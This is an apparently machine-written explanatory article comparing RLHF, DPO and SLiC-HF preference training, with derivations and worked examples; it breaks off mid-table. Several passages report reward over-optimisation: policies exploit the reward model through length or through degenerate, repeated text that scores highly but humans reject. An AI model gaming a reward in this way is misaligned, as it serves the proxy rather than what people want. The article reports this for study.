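# RLHF, DPO and SLiC-HF: how three ways of training language models on human preferences compare

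## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback (SLiC-HF) are three methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training so that people like its responses better. All three learn from comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. RLHF is the oldest. It uses the comparisons to train a scoring model, then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO and SLiC-HF both appeared in May 2023, and both can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert counts SLiC-HF as the first modern method of this kind, although DPO was the one developers adopted.

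Researchers disagree about how different the three methods are. Some think they are nearly the same method in different notation, while others think the similarity is mostly theoretical. Any comparison has to start with RLHF, because DPO and SLiC-HF began as simpler substitutes for it.

### Language models as probability distributions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). A language model is therefore a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy and is usually written π.

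Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over tokens:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

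Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before any of the three methods. Developers collect example responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those examples, so the model learns to imitate them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued that imitation falls short of what developers want, partly because the SFT loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. The loss also pushes the model towards every example in the data, including the poor ones.

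Even a well-trained model's log-probability is a poor score of quality. Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from a model they had already trained on human feedback, and found that log-probability under their SFT models agreed with human choices no more than half the time, which is no better than random guessing.

### Collecting preference pairs

The work by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI is the best case to follow in detail, because later researchers kept returning to it. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reused the OpenAI data and compared its summaries with those from the OpenAI models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the whole procedure with open models.

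The task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those whose writer's summary was 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of these posts concern relationships, so the dataset is narrow for its size. The researchers trained SFT models on the post writers' summaries, then hired labelers to compare summaries two at a time, which produced 64,832 comparisons.

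Each comparison yields a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, together called a preference pair. The labels are noisy. On one subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. To show how hard the choice can be, the researchers picked a case in which labelers compared two summaries of a post by a bride anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. The first summary got a detail wrong, and the second was accurate but missed the point of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

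The compared summaries came from many sources, including the Reddit authors themselves, successive SFT models, and policies that had already gone through a round of reinforcement learning. According to the paper's breakdown of the final training data, roughly 44% of the pairs included one human-written summary, and roughly 23% included at least one summary from an earlier reinforcement-learned policy. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for this mixture and wrote that they chose what seemed best at the time.

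### From comparisons to scores

A four-to-three split among labelers suggests treating a preference as a probability. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption in the statistics of paired comparisons, does this by giving each response a single number, its reward r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers y to y′ then depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

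The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 50%. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73.1%. A difference of 2 gives 88.1%. The four-to-three split over the wedding post would correspond to a difference of about 0.29.

Under this formula, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so rewards have no natural zero. Because each response has a single reward, the model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) describe replacing pairwise preferences with these pointwise rewards as one of two approximations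 on which RLHF relies. The other is that a reward model trained on the collected responses will give sensible scores to the different responses that the policy later produces.

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers fit them. Stiennon and colleagues took an SFT model, added a layer that outputs one number for a whole summary, and trained this reward model to minimise the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all the preference pairs

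The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred summary higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores it lower by 1. Training therefore raises the preferred summary's score relative to the other's, with the strongest push on pairs that the reward model gets wrong. Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, Stiennon and colleagues shifted them all after training so that the Reddit authors' summaries averaged 0.

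In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters picked the human-preferred summary in 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of held-out pairs. The largest model came close to the 72% rate at which Stiennon's labelers agreed with each other. Huang and colleagues also checked calibration, that is, whether a score difference of 1 corresponds to picking the preferred summary 73% of the time. Accuracy rose with the score difference but did not follow the sigmoid closely. They suspected that the cause was the held-out data, which includes comparisons between 241 different combinations of summary sources, while the training data has 47.

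Some of the reward model's errors are systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher about two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time. Edits that lengthened the summary showed no such gap. A policy trained against this reward model can therefore gain some extra reward just by writing more.

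### The objective: reward minus a penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, the next step trains the policy, starting from a copy of the SFT model. A second copy stays fixed and serves as the reference model, π_ref. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

(expected reward r(x, y)) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts from the dataset and over responses that the policy itself generates. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses from π. The number β sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference model. In practice the developer computes a penalised reward for every sampled response:

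R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Suppose the policy stops producing a set of responses to which the reference model gives half of its probability, and doubles the probability of all the others. KL(π, π_ref) is then log 2, about 0.69. The reverse, KL(π_ref, π), would be infinite, because it averages over the reference model's responses, including those that the policy never produces. RLHF uses the first order, so it penalizes a policy lightly for dropping responses but heavily for moving onto responses that the reference model makes very improbable.

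Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their main runs. Their final policy with 6.7 billion parameters ended at a KL divergence of 14 from its SFT model, giving a penalty of 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 units of reward. At that divergence, a typical summary sampled from the policy was about a million times more probable than under the SFT model. For a summary of 40 tokens, this requires a rise of only about 42% in the probability of each token.

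*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the penalty, and either fixed β or adjusted it during training to reach a chosen divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty rewards variety, which discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

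Strong evidence supports the second purpose. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by the Reddit posters. As the penalty weakened, the quality judged by labelers rose and then fell, while the quality predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. At a divergence of 250, the policy answered posts about gymnastics, a broken fridge and an unpaid share of rent with nearly the same misspelt rant, in which phrases such as "negatively effecting" and "pls halp" kept recurring.

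Huang and colleagues encountered the same problem by accident. Two of their smallest policies drifted to divergences of around 50 and 85 at the standard β of 0.05, and produced summaries with no spaces between words. GPT-3.5, the language model that served as judge, preferred these summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Yet both policies scored higher than the others of their size on the full objective that RLHF maximises, including the penalty. Proving that another method maximises this objective would therefore not show that it produces good text, because the quality of text at the maximum depends on the reward model and the choice of β.

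### The algorithm: proximal policy optimisation

The objective contains an average over responses that the policy generates, and there are far too many possible responses to list. Developers therefore work from samples. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. One round goes as follows:

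1. The policy generates a batch of summaries for posts from the dataset.
2. The reward model scores each finished summary, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A value model estimates, at each token, how much reward the rest of the summary will bring.
4. The program compares what happened with that estimate. The difference is the token's advantage.
5. An update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

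RLHF uses a value model because the score arrives only at the end of a response. In one example summary from Huang and colleagues, the last token receives a score of 4.5 and every other token receives only a small KL penalty. The value model spreads that late signal over the earlier tokens, and after training it behaves much like a reward model that scores each token. Stiennon and colleagues found that giving the value model its own network led to a clearly higher reward than sharing one with the policy.

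Clipping is PPO's other distinctive feature. A large update based on one batch could wreck the policy, so PPO tracks the ratio q between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. It then maximises the average of

min(q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds q within the stated range. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Take a token with a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further brings nothing more from that batch. For a token with a negative advantage the gain stops once its probability has fallen to 0.08. Taking the minimum of the two terms means that clipping can remove a gain but never hide a loss. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), this approximates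 a trust region, meaning a bound on how far a single update may move the policy, without the heavier computation of an earlier algorithm.

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit changes to the policy. Clipping limits the size of each step, measured from the policy as it was one batch ago, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the fixed SFT model. A policy can still move far from the SFT model in small, clipped steps, as it did in the runs with a divergence of 250.

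Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO for a million sampled summaries. Labelers then preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. Part of the gain came from length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries within the limit. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounts for about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) later extended the method from summaries to many kinds of written instructions, starting with the language model GPT-3.

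### Separating the objective from the algorithm

People often say "RLHF" when they mean PPO, which confuses comparisons with DPO. The RLHF objective assigns a score to every possible policy, and the highest-scoring policy depends only on the prompts, the reward model, β and the reference model. PPO is one procedure for searching for that policy, and it may end with one that scores much lower.

Other procedures can optimise the same objective. *REBEL* (2024) compared PPO with two simpler reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO, on the TL;DR task, all with a KL coefficient of 0.05. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) replaced PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each possible next token, and reported that this algorithm, run with PPO's default settings, was competitive with PPO on the same task. Lambert describes DPO and its relatives as another way to solve the RLHF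 problem, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning optimiser.

Claims that RLHF and DPO are equivalent concern the objective. The RLHF objective has a single best policy, given by an exact formula, and under certain assumptions that same policy minimizes the DPO loss. These claims don't cover training details such as clipping, value models or sampling a million summaries, so one can accept the mathematics and still expect a PPO run and a DPO run to produce different policies.

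### Three senses of "similar"

Much of the disagreement over these methods comes from people using the word "similar" for different things. At least three senses are in play.

Two methods can be similar in having the **same optimum**, meaning that the same policy is best by both standards. The usual test assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that runs until no improvement remains.

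RLHF's reward model and SLiC-HF both use a loss that falls as the margin between the preferred and the rejected response grows, but they compute that margin differently. In the reward model it is a difference of learned scores, while in SLiC-HF, as Zhao and colleagues published it, it is a difference of the policy's own log-probabilities. The shape of the loss also differs. The reward model's logistic loss is a smooth curve, while SLiC-HF's hinge loss falls in a straight line and stays at zero once the margin is large enough. If only the shape differed, it would be fair to call them one method with two loss functions.

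**Same resulting behaviour** is judged from actual training runs, by how often people prefer the responses, how long the responses are, and how far the policy has moved from its reference model. Two methods can match on one of these measures and differ on another. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-N, a simple alternative that samples N summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score. At the same average reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy was farther from the SFT model.

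Two methods can also have the same optimum in theory but produce different results in training. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same comparisons as their reward models, in the same order, and with the same β as their PPO runs (0.05). A DPO model's implicit reward is based on how much more probable it makes a response than the reference model does. This implicit reward identified the human-preferred summary less often than the separate reward model did, at all three model sizes and over four random seeds. One cause they suspected was that DPO models are harder to train, because a reward model can change a score a great deal through its single output layer, while a DPO model has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to achieve the same change.

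## The case that DPO and RLHF have the same solution

The case for equivalence rests on the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used that formula to turn the reward model's loss into a loss on the language model itself. They argued that minimising the new loss produces that best policy. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the two methods mathematically equivalent in the sense that their losses, averaged over unlimited data, have the same minimiser.

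### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt x and suppose that the reward of every response is known. A policy's score on the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

The term r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), so both terms in the bracket fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The sum now resembles a KL divergence, except that the quantities π_ref·exp(r/β) do not add up to 1 and so do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total fixes that. Call the total Z(x), the normaliser, and define

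π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*.

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results. Raising a response's reward by β multiplies its probability relative to the others by e (about 2.72). If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the formula does too, however high the reward.

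Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability π_ref | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| π_ref · exp(r) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Best policy π* | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| log(π*/π_ref) | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

The third row adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fourth row. The best policy scores log Z = 1.027 on the objective. The reference model scores 0.7, its average reward, because its penalty is zero. A policy that always answers C gets the maximum reward of 2, but its penalty is log 5, or 1.609, so it scores 0.391, less than the reference model.

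Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work. It is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^188 responses of 40 tokens, and even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation. PPO avoids the sum by searching for π* through sampling, while in DPO, Z(x) cancels out.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

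The formula for π* runs from a reward to a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reverse:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the difference between two rewards it cancels:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))

The last row of the table confirms this. The log-ratios rise by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C, as the rewards do. Each log-ratio is lower than its reward by 1.027, the missing log Z.

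The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a policy π. Anyone with a trained policy and its reference model can compute it for any response, which explains the second half of the DPO paper's title, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Lambert thinks readers often miss that DPO at its core fits a reward model, although it looks like a way of training a policy directly.

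Rafailov and colleagues prove that implicit rewards can represent the same preferences and best policies as ordinary rewards, even though probabilities have to add up to 1 and ordinary reward scores do not. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, and they have the same best policy, because the extra amount cancels when Z(x) rescales the probabilities. Each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), which in the example is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973). The proof requires β to be positive and the reference model to give every response a probability above zero.

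### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues replaced the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in implicit reward, then trained the policy to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a preference pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

averaged over all the pairs. This is the reward model's loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of the learned score. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair: the policy's and the reference model's, for each of the two responses. The same substitution also works when people rank several responses at once, under a generalisation of Bradley-Terry known as the Plackett-Luce model.

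Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which developers sample pairs of responses from the reference model, collect labels and minimise the loss. They acknowledge that in practice developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from an unreleased model. In that case, developers first train a reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the unreleased one.

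The gradient of the loss, which determines each training update, is

∇loss = −β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. An update moves the parameters against the gradient, in the direction that widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the preferred response leads by 2 in implicit reward, the weight falls to 0.12. If it trails by 2, the weight is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly and eases off on the rest. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a naive version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

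The weight also depends on β. With the default of 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used, a lead of 2 in implicit reward requires a log-ratio difference of 20, so the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must be about 485 million times its value under the reference model. With the β of 0.5 they used for summarising Reddit posts, a factor of about 55 is enough. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the weight on a pair becomes small, just as a small β in RLHF weakens the penalty for moving away from it.

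### Why the minimum lies at the RLHF optimum

Disagreement among the labels stops DPO from widening the gap between two responses forever, even though the loss on a single labelled pair keeps falling as the preferred response pulls ahead. In the three-response example, B has a reward 1 higher than A, so under Bradley-Terry about 731 of every 1,000 comparisons favour B and 269 favour A. At the start every label has a weight of 0.5, so the total push is about 365 towards B and 135 towards A. Once B leads by 1 in implicit reward, each label for B has a weight of 0.269 and each label for A a weight of 0.731. The total push is then 731 × 0.269 towards B and 269 × 0.731 towards A, and the two cancel. If B's lead grew to 2, the push towards A would be larger and would shrink the lead back towards 1.

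The same balance holds for B and C at a gap of 1, and for A and C at a gap of 2. A single policy can satisfy all three conditions. Its log-ratios must rise by 1 from A to B and again from B to C, and its probabilities must add up to 1. The only policy that meets these requirements is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the RLHF optimum.

The loss values confirm this. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the average DPO loss is 0.693 for the reference model and 0.510 for the RLHF optimum. It is 0.608 for the policy (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), which doubles all the reward differences. That policy would be the RLHF optimum for β = 0.5, but at β = 1 its predictions are too confident. Compared with the optimum, its higher loss on labels that contradict its predictions outweighs its lower loss on labels that agree with them.

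Because the pushes cancel separately on each pair, the location of the minimum does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Calandriello and colleagues prove a related result for an online form of DPO, in which the current policy generates the responses being compared. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is also a stationary point of online DPO, meaning the average update there is zero.

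### A wider family of objectives

Azar and colleagues reached the equivalence from a more general starting point. Their objective, ΨPO, contains no reward at all. It asks for the policy that maximises

(average of Ψ(p(y preferred to y′))) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed policy μ that generated the compared responses, and p is the true probability that a person prefers y. Ψ is any function that never decreases as the probability rises, and each choice of Ψ defines a different method.

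Azar and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that if the Bradley-Terry model is true, the best policies for RLHF, DPO and ΨPO with the logit Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) are identical. The logit maps a probability of 0.5 to 0, 0.731 to 1 and 0.881 to 2. Under Bradley-Terry, p is the sigmoid of r(y) − r(y′), and the logit undoes the sigmoid, so Ψ(p) = r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is a constant, so the same policy maximises the ΨPO and RLHF objectives. For DPO, Azar and colleagues rely on the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, so the proposition does not independently support that step.

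In the example, if μ picks A, B and C equally often, the average reward is 1 and the rewards (0, 1, 2) become (−1, 0, 1), which leaves the best policy unchanged. A different Ψ would change it. Azar and colleagues also propose a method called IPO, which sets Ψ(q) = q and so maximises the preference probability itself. With the same μ and β, its best policy is (0.428, 0.315, 0.257), much closer to the reference model. RLHF and DPO therefore have the same best policy, but methods in this family do not automatically share one.

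The proposition and its proof cover only ΨPO, RLHF and DPO. Azar and colleagues mention SLiC-HF in their introduction, but only as another method that learns from preferences without a reward model. The SLiC-HF loss that Zhao and colleagues published has no reference model, so the substitution behind DPO cannot be applied to it. Extending the equivalence to SLiC-HF would take a different argument.

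### When the Bradley-Terry model is false

Proposition 1 assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which they may not. Azar and colleagues remove this assumption in Proposition 4. They compare DPO with RLHF as developers practise it, where the reward is the function that best fits the data under the logistic loss. The two methods then have the same best policy, even if no reward function describes the preferences correctly.

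The proof pairs every reward function r with its best policy π_r, whose DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of r. Every policy is also the best policy for some reward function, namely its own implicit reward. If a policy had a lower DPO loss than the RLHF policy, its implicit reward would therefore fit the data better than the best-fitting reward, which is a contradiction.

RLHF and DPO have the same solution even when no set of rewards can reproduce people's preferences, such as when they are circular. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. The logistic loss is lowest when all three responses have the same reward, so both methods return the reference model unchanged and learn nothing about the preferences.

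*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) extends the point to annotators with different tastes. The DPO and RLHF policies again coincide when β is the same, but both differ from the policy that maximises people's average utility. Suppose a third of people favour B over A by 6 units, and the rest favour A by 2. On average, B is better by about 0.67 units. But if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, only 41% of the pooled labels favour B, so the fitted reward ranks A higher. RLHF and DPO both learn this wrong ranking. This strengthens the case for equivalence, since a failure of the Bradley-Terry model gives developers no reason to prefer either method.

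### The objection from a bad reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF have the same solution only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data. They say Rafailov and colleagues overlooked this condition.

The condition can fail. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, while B has a reward 1 higher and β = 1. The RLHF optimum then gives A a probability of 0.768 and B a probability of 0.232. People prefer B 73% of the time, but the optimal policy writes A more than three times as often, because moving further from the reference model would increase the penalty by more than the reward. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO behaves differently because its loss always falls as the gap in favour of B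 grows, which puts its optimum at infinity.

Yang and colleagues' proof starts from the RLHF optimum, shifts some probability from the rejected to the preferred response, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it counts only the comparisons that B wins. With Bradley-Terry labels, A wins 27% of comparisons, and the DPO loss is lowest when B's implicit reward is exactly 1 higher than A's. The policy with that difference is (0.768, 0.232), which is also the RLHF optimum. The same shift of probability would lower the one-sided loss even when the condition holds, so the argument would also refute the equivalence in the cases where Yang and colleagues accept it. In an appendix, they concede that the algebraic substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response is more probable under the optimum.

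The objection is still right on two points. The policy that RLHF and DPO share can favour responses that people like less, and a developer may reasonably object to that, though the cause is the shared objective. Also, if a dataset has only one label for each pair, the labels are one-sided, and nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing.

### What the equivalence assumes

Taken together, the proofs require the following:

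1. The policy can represent the RLHF optimum, and the reward model can represent the best-fitting reward.
2. Both methods use the same β and the same reference model, which gives every relevant response a probability above zero.
3. Training finds the global optimum, in both stages of RLHF and in DPO.
4. There are enough labels for the observed proportions to match the true preference probabilities, and enough comparisons to link all the relevant responses.
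5. The best-fitting rewards are finite, which rules out pairs on which everyone agrees.

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues meets the requirement on the policy by allowing it to be any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls such a policy class tabular, because it amounts to a table with a separate entry for every response to every prompt. No real language model has that many parameters, but the paper's analysis shows that a limited model is enough if it can express the RLHF policy. The paper proves that DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the true reward is realisable, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it as an implicit reward, DPO finds it and returns the RLHF policy.

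If it cannot, the weights affect the result, and the two methods can reach different compromises. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), each method still returns the best policy for the reward it has learned, so any gap in performance then comes from one method having learned a better reward.

The requirement on comparisons fails if annotators in the three-response example compare only A and B. The DPO loss then fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's at 1.63 but places no constraint on C, so the policies (0.380, 0.620, 0) and (0.038, 0.062, 0.9) have the same loss. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, with infinitely many optimal policies. The same comparisons don't constrain a reward model's score for C either, so each of these DPO solutions corresponds to some reward function that fits the data equally well. DPO and RLHF still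 have the same set of solutions, but two training runs may well reach different ones. Annotators do not need to compare every pair, since comparing A with B and B with C would determine the ratios among all three. Yang and colleagues express the requirement as a connected graph, in which a chain of comparisons links any two responses to a prompt.

None of these results describes how a policy changes during training, and Rafailov and colleagues use the shared formula to explain why the solution might be harder to reach with PPO. They rewrite the RLHF objective so that β log Z(x) appears as a baseline subtracted from the reward of every response. The baseline doesn't affect which policy is best, but without it the updates computed from samples can vary so much that learning becomes unstable. PPO has to estimate the baseline with a value model, which can be hard to train, whereas in DPO it cancels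 out. They also report that DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence in a test on film reviews, so the two methods cannot both have reached their shared optimum there.

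## How SLiC-HF learns by ranking, without maximising a reward

RLHF and DPO both start from the goal of maximising a reward while keeping the policy close to the reference model. SLiC-HF starts more simply, from people's judgements of pairs of responses. Zhao and colleagues train the language model to rank those pairs as people do, using its own log-probabilities as the scores. They don't derive an optimal policy from a reward, and they justify the method mostly by its results.

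### The predecessor: ranking by similarity to a target text

The ranking loss predates its use with human feedback. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) to repair a weakness of imitation training. Most datasets give only one target text per input, so a model trained on them learns to give plausible texts a high probability, but not which of two plausible texts is better. The weakness appears in beam search, which looks for a highly probable output by extending several partial outputs at once. Beyond a certain number, extending more partial outputs produces worse text.

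SLiC adds a training stage after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each input in its training set, and each candidate is scored by how similar the model's internal representations of it are to those of the target text. The model is then trained on pairs of candidates, with a loss that penalises it unless the more similar candidate's log-probability is higher by at least a fixed margin.

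In the 2022 experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared this ranking loss with three others on four summarisation datasets. It raised the fine-tuned model's average score for word overlap with the target by 4.27%. A loss that maximised expected similarity, treating it as a reward, raised the score by 3.47%. They concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact similarity values. The gap is small and all four losses helped, so this is weak evidence against maximising rewards in general, but it explains why SLiC-HF kept a ranking loss.

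A summary judged by its similarity to a target gets no credit for improving on that target. SLiC-HF removes this limit by using human preference instead of similarity.

### The two terms of the loss

For a prompt x, the published SLiC-HF loss is

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The first term, the ranking term, is a hinge loss on the policy's margin, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). The loss is δ minus the margin when the margin is below δ, and zero otherwise. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the loss reaches zero when the policy makes the preferred response e (about 2.72) times as probable as the rejected one. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are −30.0 and −30.4, the margin is 0.4 and the ranking loss is 0.6.

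While the margin is below δ, each update raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, always with the same weight. A pair that falls short of δ by 0.1 gets the same weight as one that falls short by 20, and a pair that has reached δ gets none. DPO's weight, by contrast, shrinks gradually as the preferred response's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, and never reaches zero.

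The second term is the ordinary SFT loss on a target text y_ref, multiplied by λ. Despite the subscript, y_ref is not directly related to the reference model π_ref. This term keeps training the policy to imitate y_ref even after every pair has reached its margin.

### Two ways to get the pairs

The simpler variant, SLiC-HF-direct, trains directly on the human-labelled preference pairs, so it needs no reward model and generates no text during training. Zhao and colleagues used the roughly 64,000 comparisons from OpenAI's TL;DR work, in which the summaries came from other models.

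The other variant, SLiC-HF-sample-rank, is closer to the 2022 method:

1. Developers train a labelling model on the human comparisons.
2. The SFT model generates eight summaries for each post in its training set.
3. The labelling model judges these summaries, which gives new pairs of better and worse ones.
4. The policy, starting as a copy of the SFT model, trains on the new pairs with the loss above.

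Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of labelling model. Their reward model takes one summary and predicts the word "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the score. Their ranking model takes two summaries together and predicts "A" or "B". To rank eight candidates, they ran a knockout tournament with the ranking model, and each of the seven comparisons gave a training pair. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model picked the preferred summary 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%.

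Sample-and-rank can therefore involve a reward model, but it uses the scores only to decide which summary is better. Candidates scored 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same kind of training pair as candidates scored 0.9 and 0.1. In RLHF the size of the difference would matter, because the policy receives reward in proportion to it.

Zhao and colleagues argue that ranking avoids two sources of noise. People give pairwise judgements, and converting these into a separate score for each summary loses some accuracy. Zhao and colleagues estimate this loss from the gap of about two percentage points between their labelling models. PPO also needs a value model to estimate how good an unfinished summary is, which they expect even human raters to find very hard. They conjecture that avoiding this noise helps, but their experiments do not isolate the effect.

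### No reference model in the margin

SLiC-HF differs from DPO most clearly in how it treats the probabilities the SFT model already assigns to responses. Two preference pairs with δ = 1 can illustrate this at the start of training, when the policy is still identical to the SFT model.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| SFT log-probability of preferred response | −40 | −50 |
| SFT log-probability of rejected response | −45 | −40 |
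| Policy's margin at the start | 5 | −10 |
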